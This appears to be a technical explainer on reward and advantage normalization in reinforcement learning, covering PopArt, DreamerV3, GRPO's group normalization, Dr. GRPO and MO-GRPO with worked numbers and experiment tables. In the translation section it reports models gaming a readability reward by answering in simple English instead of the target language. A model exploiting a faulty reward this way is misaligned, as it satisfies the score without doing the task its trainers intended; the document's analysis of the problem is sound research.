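When an attempt receives several rewards, a trainer can fit one critic to their weighted sum or give each reward its own output, usually called a *value head*. An early example of separate heads is Random Network Distillation, an exploration method that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. It adds a dense novelty bonus to the sparse score of a difficult Atari game. The bonus is the error of a network trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. This error is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as the agent revisits them.

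The bonus varies greatly between games and fades during training, so Burda and colleagues divided it by a running standard deviation of its returns. They clipped the game's own rewards to between −1 and 1. One value head predicted the returns from the game and the other predicted those from the bonus. They computed an advantage for each and added the two, weighting the game's advantage by 2 and the bonus's by 1.

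Separate heads cannot balance the two rewards on their own. Returns add up, so if both heads predict perfectly and use the same discount, the sum of the two advantages equals the advantage of the summed reward. Burda and colleagues expected two heads to help anyway, since they give the critic more detailed feedback, but a single head did slightly better when both rewards stopped at the end of a game. They kept two heads because they wanted the novelty bonus to continue across games and to have a different discount. Separate heads without separate scales also brought no gain in Hessel and colleagues' control or in the unscaled ten-output agent.

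What changes the balance is a scale for each reward:

A = w_dense A_dense / s_dense + w_sparse A_sparse / s_sparse

In the earlier worked example, the dense reward contributed 0.2 and the sparse reward 0.0995. When each reward has its own scale, the dense reward contributes 0.1 and the sparse reward 1, as the designer intended. *When should agents explore?* (2021) used this combination, with a second head for the novelty bonus and Schaul and colleagues' scaling on both heads.

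The correction is exact only if all prompts are alike. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 1% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The sparse reward's standard deviation over all attempts is 0.436, and a running scale will settle near that value. Within the hard prompts, the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the sparse reward's contribution after scaling is only 0.23. Within the others it is 1.15. If the dense reward contributes 0.1 everywhere, it has 44% of the sparse reward's influence on the hard prompts and 9% on the others. (Group normalization uses each prompt's own standard deviation.)

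Dividing by a running scale can also shrink the influence of a reward whose returns are predictable. Suppose a reward's returns have a standard deviation of 10, but the critic can predict most of that variation from the prompt, so the advantages have a standard deviation of only 1. Dividing by 10 reduces this to 0.1. If a second reward's returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the critic can predict none of the variation, its advantages still have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling. With equal coefficients, the second reward would then have ten times the influence of the first.

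### When almost every return is zero

Sparse rewards cause the most trouble for any method that divides by an estimated scale. If one attempt in 10,000 earns a reward of 1, the standard deviation is 0.01, and normalization multiplies every advantage by 100. The designer wants this for the rare success, but it also multiplies the critic's errors. If the critic predicts 0.02 for an attempt that earns nothing, the advantage of −0.02 becomes −2.

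90% of batches of 1,000 attempts contain no success. In such a batch, the sparse reward can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, yet errors of 0.02 in its critic produce advantages of size 2. The normalized dense reward, with its coefficient of 0.1, produces advantages of about 0.1. The critic's errors tend to cancel over many attempts, as a baseline's errors do, but until then they can outweigh the dense reward.

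Before the first success, the estimated scale falls towards zero, so dividing by it can multiply the critic's errors without limit. Practical methods therefore set a lower bound on the scale. Hessel and colleagues used 0.0001, which prevents division by zero but still allows errors to grow 10,000-fold. Schaul and colleagues set the bound to the typical size of the untrained critic's predictions, about 0.01, so that noise from the network's random starting weights never grows much larger than 1. They also use the current batch's scale when it is larger than the running estimate, so the first reward counts towards the scale before the critic learns from it.

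DreamerV3 has a much higher bound. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe this agent in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration, and was the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human data or a staged curriculum. The policy's advantages are

(G − v) / max(1, S)

where S is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. The percentiles keep a few exceptional returns from inflating the scale. The bound of 1 means that the method shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones.

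This asymmetry is meant to help exploration. DreamerV3 gets a small fixed bonus for keeping its actions varied. When the agent has found no real reward, its advantages are mostly critic error and should stay small enough for the bonus to outweigh them. Hafner and colleagues write that dividing by the standard deviation can fail when rewards are sparse, because the standard deviation is then close to zero. They found no settings that made either that method or normalizing the advantages directly stable across all their domains. DreamerV3 combines many techniques, so its overall success doesn't show how much this one contributes.

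The effect of a bound of 1 depends on the units of the reward. If a designer divides every reward by 1,000, S falls below 1, the method applies no correction, and the exploration bonus outweighs the reward. Because S is computed from percentiles, it is also zero when fewer than 5% of the returns in each batch differ from zero, however large those returns are, so a rare reward of 1,000 is not scaled down.

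Other methods avoid fixed units by deriving the bound from the rewards. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides rewards by the running standard deviation of the returns, with a lower bound on the divisor proportional to the largest return so far. After one success, the bound remains even if further successes are rare. The method does not subtract a mean from the rewards, because in tasks that can end early, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best. For example, a positive constant would reward the agent for prolonging an attempt.

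For language models, *EasyPPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to the critic's loss. It divides the loss on each prompt by the standard deviation of that prompt's returns, because prompts with more variable returns otherwise produce larger gradients. The divisor has a lower bound equal to the range of the reward divided by 2√n, where n is the number of responses to the prompt. For a pass/fail reward and 16 responses, this bound is 0.125. A group with one success has a standard deviation of 0.242, so a group in which all responses score the same gets about twice as much weight in the critic's training. In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, the division made the gradient's size depend much less on the variability of the returns. It balances how much the critic learns from each prompt, but doesn't address the balance between rewards in the policy's advantages.

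The number of samples used to estimate the scale also matters. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a method that randomly changes copies of a model's weights and compares their scores. With only two copies, dividing by the standard deviation always gives scores of +1 and −1, whether the original scores differed by 1 or 0.001. With few copies and a sparse pass/fail reward, normalization amplifies the noise in the estimated scale, so the paper recommends a lower bound in this case too.

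### A test across reward scales

*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tests PopArt on Catch, a game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained A2C, a standard actor-critic method, with and without PopArt. Each score summarizes 12 runs, on a scale where random play is 0 and perfect play is 1.

| Reward multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
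|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt completely fixed the failure at the large reward scale but had no effect at the small one. An agent can learn Catch with rewards that small. Disco103, an update rule that was found by computer search and keeps its own record of past training, scored 0.828 at a scale of 0.001.

Plain A2C probably fails at the small scale because its exploration bonus is too large relative to the rewards, which is also why a fixed bound can fail. The bonus in Luo's A2C agent had a coefficient of 0.01, while the rewards were 0.001. It is less clear why PopArt did not correct this, since dividing by the true scale should have restored the rewards to a normal size.

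One possible cause is that PopArt's scale s rises much faster than it falls. Suppose s starts at 1 and β is 0.0003, the value that Hessel and colleagues used. A single return of 1,000 raises s to about 17, because the running average includes the square of the return. But returns close to zero shrink that average by at most 0.03% per update. After 2,000 updates, the number of training iterations in Luo's test, s would still be 0.74. PopArt would then divide rewards of 0.001 by 0.74, so the agent would train on rewards almost as small as it would without PopArt.

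## What does group normalization do to a single sparse reward?

PopArt divides by a running scale, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's group. GRPO's division changes how strongly a pass/fail reward acts on different prompts, even when that is the only reward.

### The advantage of a rare success

Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model solves a prompt with probability p. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the advantages by putting these values into GRPO's formula:

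success: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

The same formulas are exact for a small group if p is the share of its responses that are correct. With one success among eight responses, p = 1/8, so the success has an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −√(1/7) ≈ −0.38.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
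|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Mroueh interprets GRPO as reinforcing successes more than it penalizes failures when success is rare, and doing the opposite when success is common. This is true of each response, but the totals across the group balance. In the first row, the one success has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven failures have a combined advantage of −2.65.

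The advantage energy (the sum of squared advantages) doesn't depend on the number of successes either. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRiMS* that it always equals the group size, here 8, in an active group. Under GRPO, the coefficient on a lone reward also has no effect, because multiplying the reward by 10 multiplies σ by 10 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

### The arcsine objective

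Without the division, the expected gradient on a prompt is ∇p, because the expected value of a pass/fail reward is p. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative is

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

In the limit of large groups, GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts rather than the average of p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. An improvement of one percentage point therefore counts for more when p is near 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%. Going from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, raises 2 arcsin √p by 0.083, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.020.

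Hard prompts can still contribute less to the update than prompts with a 50% success rate after rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Suppose each prompt has its own parameter, the log-odds of success, so that the gradient of its success rate p is p(1 − p). Without the division, the gradient is 0.25 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.0099 for one with a 1% success rate, 25 times smaller. With the division, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.0995, so the gap narrows to a factor of 5.

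Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate. With one prompt, maximizing any increasing function of the success rate p also maximizes p. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model would reach a maximum by solving all of them, whichever function it was trained on. The choice affects the path training takes, and they consider its practical effects hard to predict.

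### How often a group is active

The arcsine objective assumes that the trainer knows each prompt's true success rate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that a real group gives only a noisy estimate, and a silent group gives no update. A group is active only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For eight responses, this is about 8% at a success rate of 1%, 57% at 10% and 99% at 50%. A hard prompt therefore gets a large weight in theory but usually contributes nothing. (If there is a second reward that does vary, it alone sets the advantages in these groups.)

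*DRIFT* (2026) uses this probability to choose which prompts get full-strength GRPO updates, and sets the limits at success rates of 20% and 80%. With eight responses per group, at least 83% of groups in that range are active.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups are on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. They found that 44% of prompts would give no update with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% on every attempt. If those recorded rates were exact, these problems would give no update at any group size, but some of them probably have a true success rate slightly above 0% or below 100%.

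### How the two effects combine

Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update from one group is exactly

σ × (average score of the correct responses − average score of the incorrect ones)

where "score" means the gradient of a response's log-probability. Averaging this over every possible number of successes, with silent groups counted as zero, gives the weight that GRPO really puts on a unit of improvement. Davis and Recht give a general formula for this weight. For groups of eight it works out as follows:

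| Success rate | Active groups | Weight in the large-group limit | Weight with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 34% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 57% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 99% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Groups in which every response gets the same reward contribute no gradient, and this cancels most of the extra weight on hard prompts. As the success rate p approaches zero, the large-group weight grows without limit, but the actual weight approaches √(G − 1), the advantage of a single success in a group of size G. For groups of eight, this limit is 2.65, only about 1.4 times the weight at a 50% success rate.

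This is because an active group has at least one success, so its success rate cannot be very low when the group is small. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, an active group of eight still has a success rate of at least 12.5%. GRPO then gives a lone success an advantage of 2.65, whereas normalizing with the true success rate would give 9.95. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that looking only at active groups biases the estimated advantage, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

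Bay and Yearick calculated the share of the total gradient on Big-Math that comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, the division raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised it from 14.3% to 17.0%.

### Larger groups and resampling

Larger groups are active more often, but they also change the weights. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 is active 47% of the time and the weight rises from 2.6 to 6.7. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses to reach 95% of its large-group gradient, while one with a 5% success rate needs 69. Changing the group size to reduce noise therefore also changes how much hard prompts count.

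Group size matters far less without the division. The weight is then (G − 1)/G at every success rate, or 0.88 for groups of eight and 0.98 for groups of 64. On a hard prompt, most groups still give no signal, but the rare successes have large enough advantages to make up for this on average. Their rarity makes the update noisier but doesn't change its expected direction.

Another option is to replace the silent groups, as DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does. It samples extra prompts and discards silent groups until the batch contains only active ones. This gives the batch more useful comparisons, but a hard prompt has the same low chance of producing an active group each time it is drawn, so the balance between prompts stays roughly the same. The balance changes if the trainer keeps sampling the same prompt until its group is active. At a success rate of 1%, that takes 13 groups of eight on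 average and makes the prompt's contribution 13 times as large.

Bay and Yearick tested resampling in a simulation with groups of eight and 6,000 prompts, each modeled as a single adjustable success probability. After 150 steps, success on the hardest quarter of the prompts averaged 99% with GRPO and 88% without dividing by the standard deviation. Resampling was the fastest method but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of the division. If the learning rates were equal, GRPO took larger steps, because dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 at least doubles every advantage. The prompts also shared no parameters, so progress on one could not affect another.

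### Leaving out the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". Their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. If one response in eight succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 and each failure's is −0.125. The expected update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the average success rate.

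The Dr. GRPO experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by σ, because Dr. GRPO also removes length normalization. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. With both normalizations removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote much shorter incorrect responses and maintained its reasoning performance. Removing length normalization explains the shorter responses better than removing the division by σ does.

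Tests that changed only the division have had mixed results:

- *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of the same name, compared division within each group, division within each minibatch and no division. It found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of response length.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division improved its scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. This was with Llama-3.1-8B and a different kind of task.

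For a pass/fail reward and small groups, by this calculation, dividing by the standard deviation should have a small effect. The standard deviation of an active group of eight is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies advantages by between 2 and 3. Adam largely cancels the part of this scaling that all prompts share.

### Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation

Bian and colleagues keep the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch:

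A_i = (r_i − μ_group) / σ_batch

Every prompt in the batch has the same divisor, so the prompts have the same relative weights as in Dr. GRPO. If 20% of the responses in a batch are correct, σ_batch is 0.4. A group with one success in eight then has an advantage energy of 5.5, and an evenly split group has 12.5, whereas GRPO would give both groups 8. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that dividing by a batch-wide constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged and preserves the convergence guarantee of the methods it studies. Dividing by a different number for each prompt breaks that guarantee.

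TRiMS trains models to reason in fewer tokens. It cuts responses off at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which makes correct answers rare, and early in training more than half of the groups had none. When advantages were divided by each group's σ, the largest was 3.75, which is the value for a single correct answer in a group of sixteen if σ is the sample standard deviation. Dividing by the σ of the whole batch halved the largest advantage to 1.88.

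The two versions earned similar rewards until about step 280, when the reward for the version with group-wide division dropped sharply. During training, that version's accuracy on the AMC maths benchmark fell below 5%, while the other's stayed above 10%. Bian and colleagues attribute the collapse to large advantages that quickly moved the policy to PPO's clipping limit, where further gradient is lost. This is stronger evidence against the division than the Magistral comparison is for it, but it comes from an unusual task in which the length limit made success artificially rare.

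Batch-wide division can produce larger advantages than GRPO. If only 1% of all responses in a batch are correct, σ_batch is 0.0995 and a lone success among eight has an advantage of 8.8, more than three times the GRPO value. TRiMS avoids this by removing silent groups before it computes advantages. Using the divisor without this filter could make training on very sparse rewards less stable.

Some methods also subtract the batch mean, as in the batch normalization formula in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025). Silent groups then have nonzero advantages. With a batch mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, every response in an all-fail group gets −0.5 and every response in an all-correct group gets 2. These values reflect the prompt's difficulty and don't show which response was better. They add noise to the update but barely change its average direction, as with any baseline that doesn't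 depend on the response.

The noise can be severe. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a model to rewrite queries and documents for a search system. Full batch normalization was almost useless because query difficulty dominated the advantages. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by a standard deviation worked best.

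### Noisy dense scores

Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier with a dense reward. In an active group of eight, a pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, but a dense reward's can be close to zero. If a reward model gives four responses 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same advantages it would give for scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1.

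Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the danger by splitting each score into true quality and random error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on every prompt. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt, where the responses differ clearly, and 0.01 on another, where they are nearly equal. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 on the first prompt and 0.98 on the second, where almost all of the advantage is now noise. Without the division, the errors' standard deviation stays at 0.05 on both prompts, and the second prompt has little influence.

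They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts with scores from a reward model:

| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct responses on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

When responses were also rewarded for differing in meaning from the others in their group, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval score from 51.6% to 55.2% and left the ArenaHard score about the same. On maths problems with an exact pass/fail checker, the division made little difference. In the retrieval experiment, group-wide division also amplified noise and harmed training.

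So the harm seems to come from noise, and a sparse reward is safe only if its checker is accurate. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, 8% of the groups of eight on an impossible problem will be active. Each will usually contain one false success with an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real success would get.

### Weighting by difficulty and sign

GRPO's division is only one way to weight prompts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* studies advantages of the form

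A = c(p) (r − b)

where c(p) sets how much prompts of each difficulty count and the baseline b sets the balance between successes and failures. In the large-group limit, GRPO has c(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)) and Dr. GRPO has c(p) = 1. Both give the most gradient to prompts with a 50% success rate, as the log-odds example showed, since the division flattens this peak but doesn't move it. To favour hard prompts, the paper multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantage by (1 − p)^(α − 1), which moves the peak to 1/(1 + α). Setting α to 2 puts it at 33%.

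The results support a moderate preference for hard prompts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the weightings with the best chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts peaked between 25% and 40%. Dr. GRPO improved its models on fairly easy problems but not on the hardest ones, so extra attempts helped them less. A stronger preference wastes updates because some unsolved prompts are impossible or have faulty checkers.

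The best weighting also depends on the model. FADE, the paper's own method, moves the peak to the current average success rate as training proceeds. These are the results on version 6 of LiveCodeBench:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, one attempt | Qwen 2.5 7B, 100 attempts | CWM 32B, one attempt | CWM 32B, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| Fixed peak at 33% | 40.3% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 82.9% |
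| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 85.3% |

The fixed weighting helped the smaller model but not the larger one. On the 2024 AIME problems, which neither model saw in training, it lowered the larger model's single-attempt score from 58.4% to 41.2%. FADE's single-attempt lead over Dr. GRPO at 32B is about one point, which is within the reported uncertainty. The tables show that difficulty weighting can matter, but they do not show whether GRPO's particular version helps, because they do not include standard GRPO.

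The relative weight of successes and failures mainly affects the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Don't Let Gains FADE* finds that giving successes extra weight makes entropy collapse, while giving failures extra weight raises it. The paper recommends starting with equal weights and increasing the weight on failures only if entropy falls too far. With one attempt, its 7B model scored 37.4% when trained with equal weights, 35.7% with the weight on failures doubled throughout training, and 29.4% when trained on successes alone.

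*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) recommends the opposite adjustment for sparse rewards. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to diagnose faults in 5G networks, without dividing by σ, and multiplied all negative advantages by a constant. The final reward was 0.72 with a constant of 1, 0.83 with 0.6 and 0.71 with 0, which ignores failures. With a constant of 0, the average response also shrank to 16 tokens. Standard GRPO, which divides by σ, reached 0.73, so removing the division made almost no difference here either, although the two methods also normalized length differently.

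Their explanation, that failures dominate the update because there are so many of them, overlooks the size of the advantages. These sum to zero in every group, so the many small negative ones already balance the few large positive ones. Giving failures less weight creates a net push towards whatever the model has just written. That push may have helped a small model on a narrow task, where settling on one way of answering does little harm. The FADE experiments also measured success over many attempts, where a loss of variety does more harm.

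## What happens when rewards with different variances are added before group normalization?

Trainers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add them, then normalize the total within the group, so a reward that dominates the sum also dominates the advantages. *MO-GRPO* (Multi-Objective GRPO; Ichihara et al., September 2025) states this as a theorem, shows models exploiting it, and proposes a simple remedy. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in a medical model, where a reward model's wide-ranging scores can outweigh pass/fail checks.

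### The first theorem

The theorem gives the correlation between one reward, R_i, and the GRPO advantage A, on the assumption that the group is infinitely large:

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X) / (σ σ_i)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The proof starts from the covariance of R_i with the total, which is σ_i² + X. GRPO divides the total by σ, so the covariance of R_i with the advantage is (σ_i² + X)/σ. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing this covariance by σ_i gives the correlation between R_i and the advantage.

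If the rewards are uncorrelated, X is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i / σ. In the paper's example, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) = 5.10, so their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. This can't fix the imbalance, because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number doesn't change the correlations.

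The uncorrelated case explains why the smaller reward improves slowly, but not why it would get worse. That happens when the rewards conflict. These are the correlations with the advantage for standard deviations of 1 and 5:

| Correlation between the rewards | GRPO, smaller reward | GRPO, larger reward | MO-GRPO, each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
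| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Under GRPO, if the correlation between the two rewards is below −1/5, the smaller reward is negatively correlated with the advantage, so training tends to lower that reward.

### Normalizing before adding

MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A = Σ (R_i − mean of R_i) / (standard deviation of R_i)

This is *per-reward normalization*. (GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published four months later, does the same but adds coefficients and a final normalization over the batch.) According to the second theorem, which also assumes infinitely large groups, each of K uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its variance. This is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three.

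For correlated rewards, the formula is (1 + Z) / √(K + Y), where Z is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others and Y is the sum of pairwise correlations, with each pair counted twice. Two rewards always come out equal, as in the last column of the table, but three or more may not. If one reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the first ends up at −0.16 and the others at 0.71. Per-reward normalization can therefore still train against a reward that is negatively correlated with most of the others.

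The paper also works through a group of three responses:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.26 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.19 | −0.16 |

GRPO gives the highest advantage to C, which has the highest total, while MO-GRPO gives it to B, which is second on both rewards. The paper's own GRPO figures for this group (−1.38, 0.43 and 0.95) contain an arithmetic error.

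MO-GRPO's advantages also stay the same if a designer replaces a reward R with aR + b, where a is positive. With several rewards, GRPO's advantages can change. Suppose translation A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for readability, while translation B scores 0.6 and 0.4. A has the higher total, 1.1 against 1.0. If the designer multiplies the readability scores by 10, B has the higher total, 4.6 against 2.9.

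Invariance is convenient when the units of a reward are arbitrary, but it also cancels any weights the designer applies before normalizing. To give rewards unequal influence, the designer has to multiply the normalized rewards by the weights. Ichihara and colleagues suggest this as an extension, but their method weights all rewards equally.

### The bandit experiment

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. This test had 50 arms. Each had a hidden value μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and three rewards measured that value:

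- R₁ was μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- R₂ was μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus 0.1 × R₁.
- R₃ was μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The policy was a small neural network that sampled groups of eight, and the researchers ran each method with five random seeds. MO-GRPO reached a higher total reward sooner. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved R₂ and R₃ slowly or not at all.

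This result says less about conflicting objectives than it seems to. On average, the three rewards equal μ, 0.9μ and μ, so they all have the same best arm. They differ only in how noisy they are. If the agent picks arms uniformly and R₂ uses the same draw of R₁, the correlations with the advantage are:

| | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| R₂ | −0.34 | 0.56 |
| R₃ | 0.30 | 0.91 |
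| Hidden value μ | 0.30 | 0.91 |

MO-GRPO helps here because the reward with the highest variance is also the least reliable, so dividing by the standard deviation removes mostly noise. The division would have done harm if the low-variance reward had been the unreliable one. It doesn't equalize the three rewards, because they are correlated.

The second experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm with four targets and one reward for closeness to each. The total reward per step averaged 1.29 with GRPO, 1.10 with Dr. GRPO and 1.48 with MO-GRPO. The best possible policy earns about 1.76. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of the first reward to 2, the totals were 1.14, 1.10 and 1.40, respectively. The experiment used five seeds, which is few for differences of this size because the reported spread was about 0.2 for every method.

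### Translation

The most striking results come from training three language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. Separately, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's translations from before and after training, judging both accuracy and readability. The win rate from these comparisons is more trustworthy than the reward scores, because the models did not train on it.

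| Model | Method | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | Before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
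| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama was the most extreme case. Avoiding difficult Japanese words raises jReadability, and Llama eventually stopped using Japanese and answered in simple English. A tenth of the way through training, its output for one sentence was still in Japanese and scored 0.33 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. By a third of the way through, its output for that sentence was in English and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

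The sum of the two rewards for that sentence rose from 1.02 to 1.56, so GRPO was improving its objective. The BLEURT score was only 0.12 lower for the answer in the wrong language. In a group split evenly between these two outputs, per-reward normalization would give each output +1 on one reward and −1 on the other. The advantages would cancel, which would remove the incentive to switch to English but not penalize the switch.

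The training records fit the variance explanation. The standard deviation of jReadability stayed above that of BLEURT, and jReadability's variance was higher for Llama, the model that exploited it most. Sarashina's accuracy of 0.69 with MO-GRPO was also close to the 0.70 it reached after training on BLEURT alone.

Qwen's win rate of 88.8% is harder to explain, because neither of its training scores moved by more than 0.01. The judge must have preferred something that the two rewards barely measure, so the win rate is weak evidence that better balance caused the improvement.

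The English–Chinese experiment replaced jReadability with TRank, for which lower scores mean easier text:

| Model | Method | BLEURT | TRank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 0.73 | −2.73 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.71 | −3.20 | 53.9% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.73 | −2.98 | 62.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.73 | −2.85 | 68.1% |
| Llama | Before training | 0.69 | −2.44 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | −2.98 | 33.2% |
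| | Dr. GRPO | 0.60 | −3.15 | 28.3% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.71 | −2.55 | 71.7% |

Llama again learned to answer in the wrong language with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Before training, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese. This share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

The researchers then tried to fix the reward itself by adding a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not classify as Chinese. The share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and Dr. GRPO and to 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The win rates were 71.5% for GRPO, 69.6% for Dr. GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. With the loophole closed, GRPO did about as well as MO-GRPO had done without the penalty, so most of MO-GRPO's lead on this task came from not exploiting a faulty reward. In German–English and Russian–English translation, the two methods had almost identical scores. Per-reward normalization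 is still useful in the more usual situation where nobody has spotted the loophole.

### Instruction following

The last experiment used two conflicting rewards. One was the score from RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that tends to give higher scores to long answers. The other was highest when an answer's length was within 10% of a reference answer's length.

| Model | Method | Reward model | Length reward |
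|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | Before training | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

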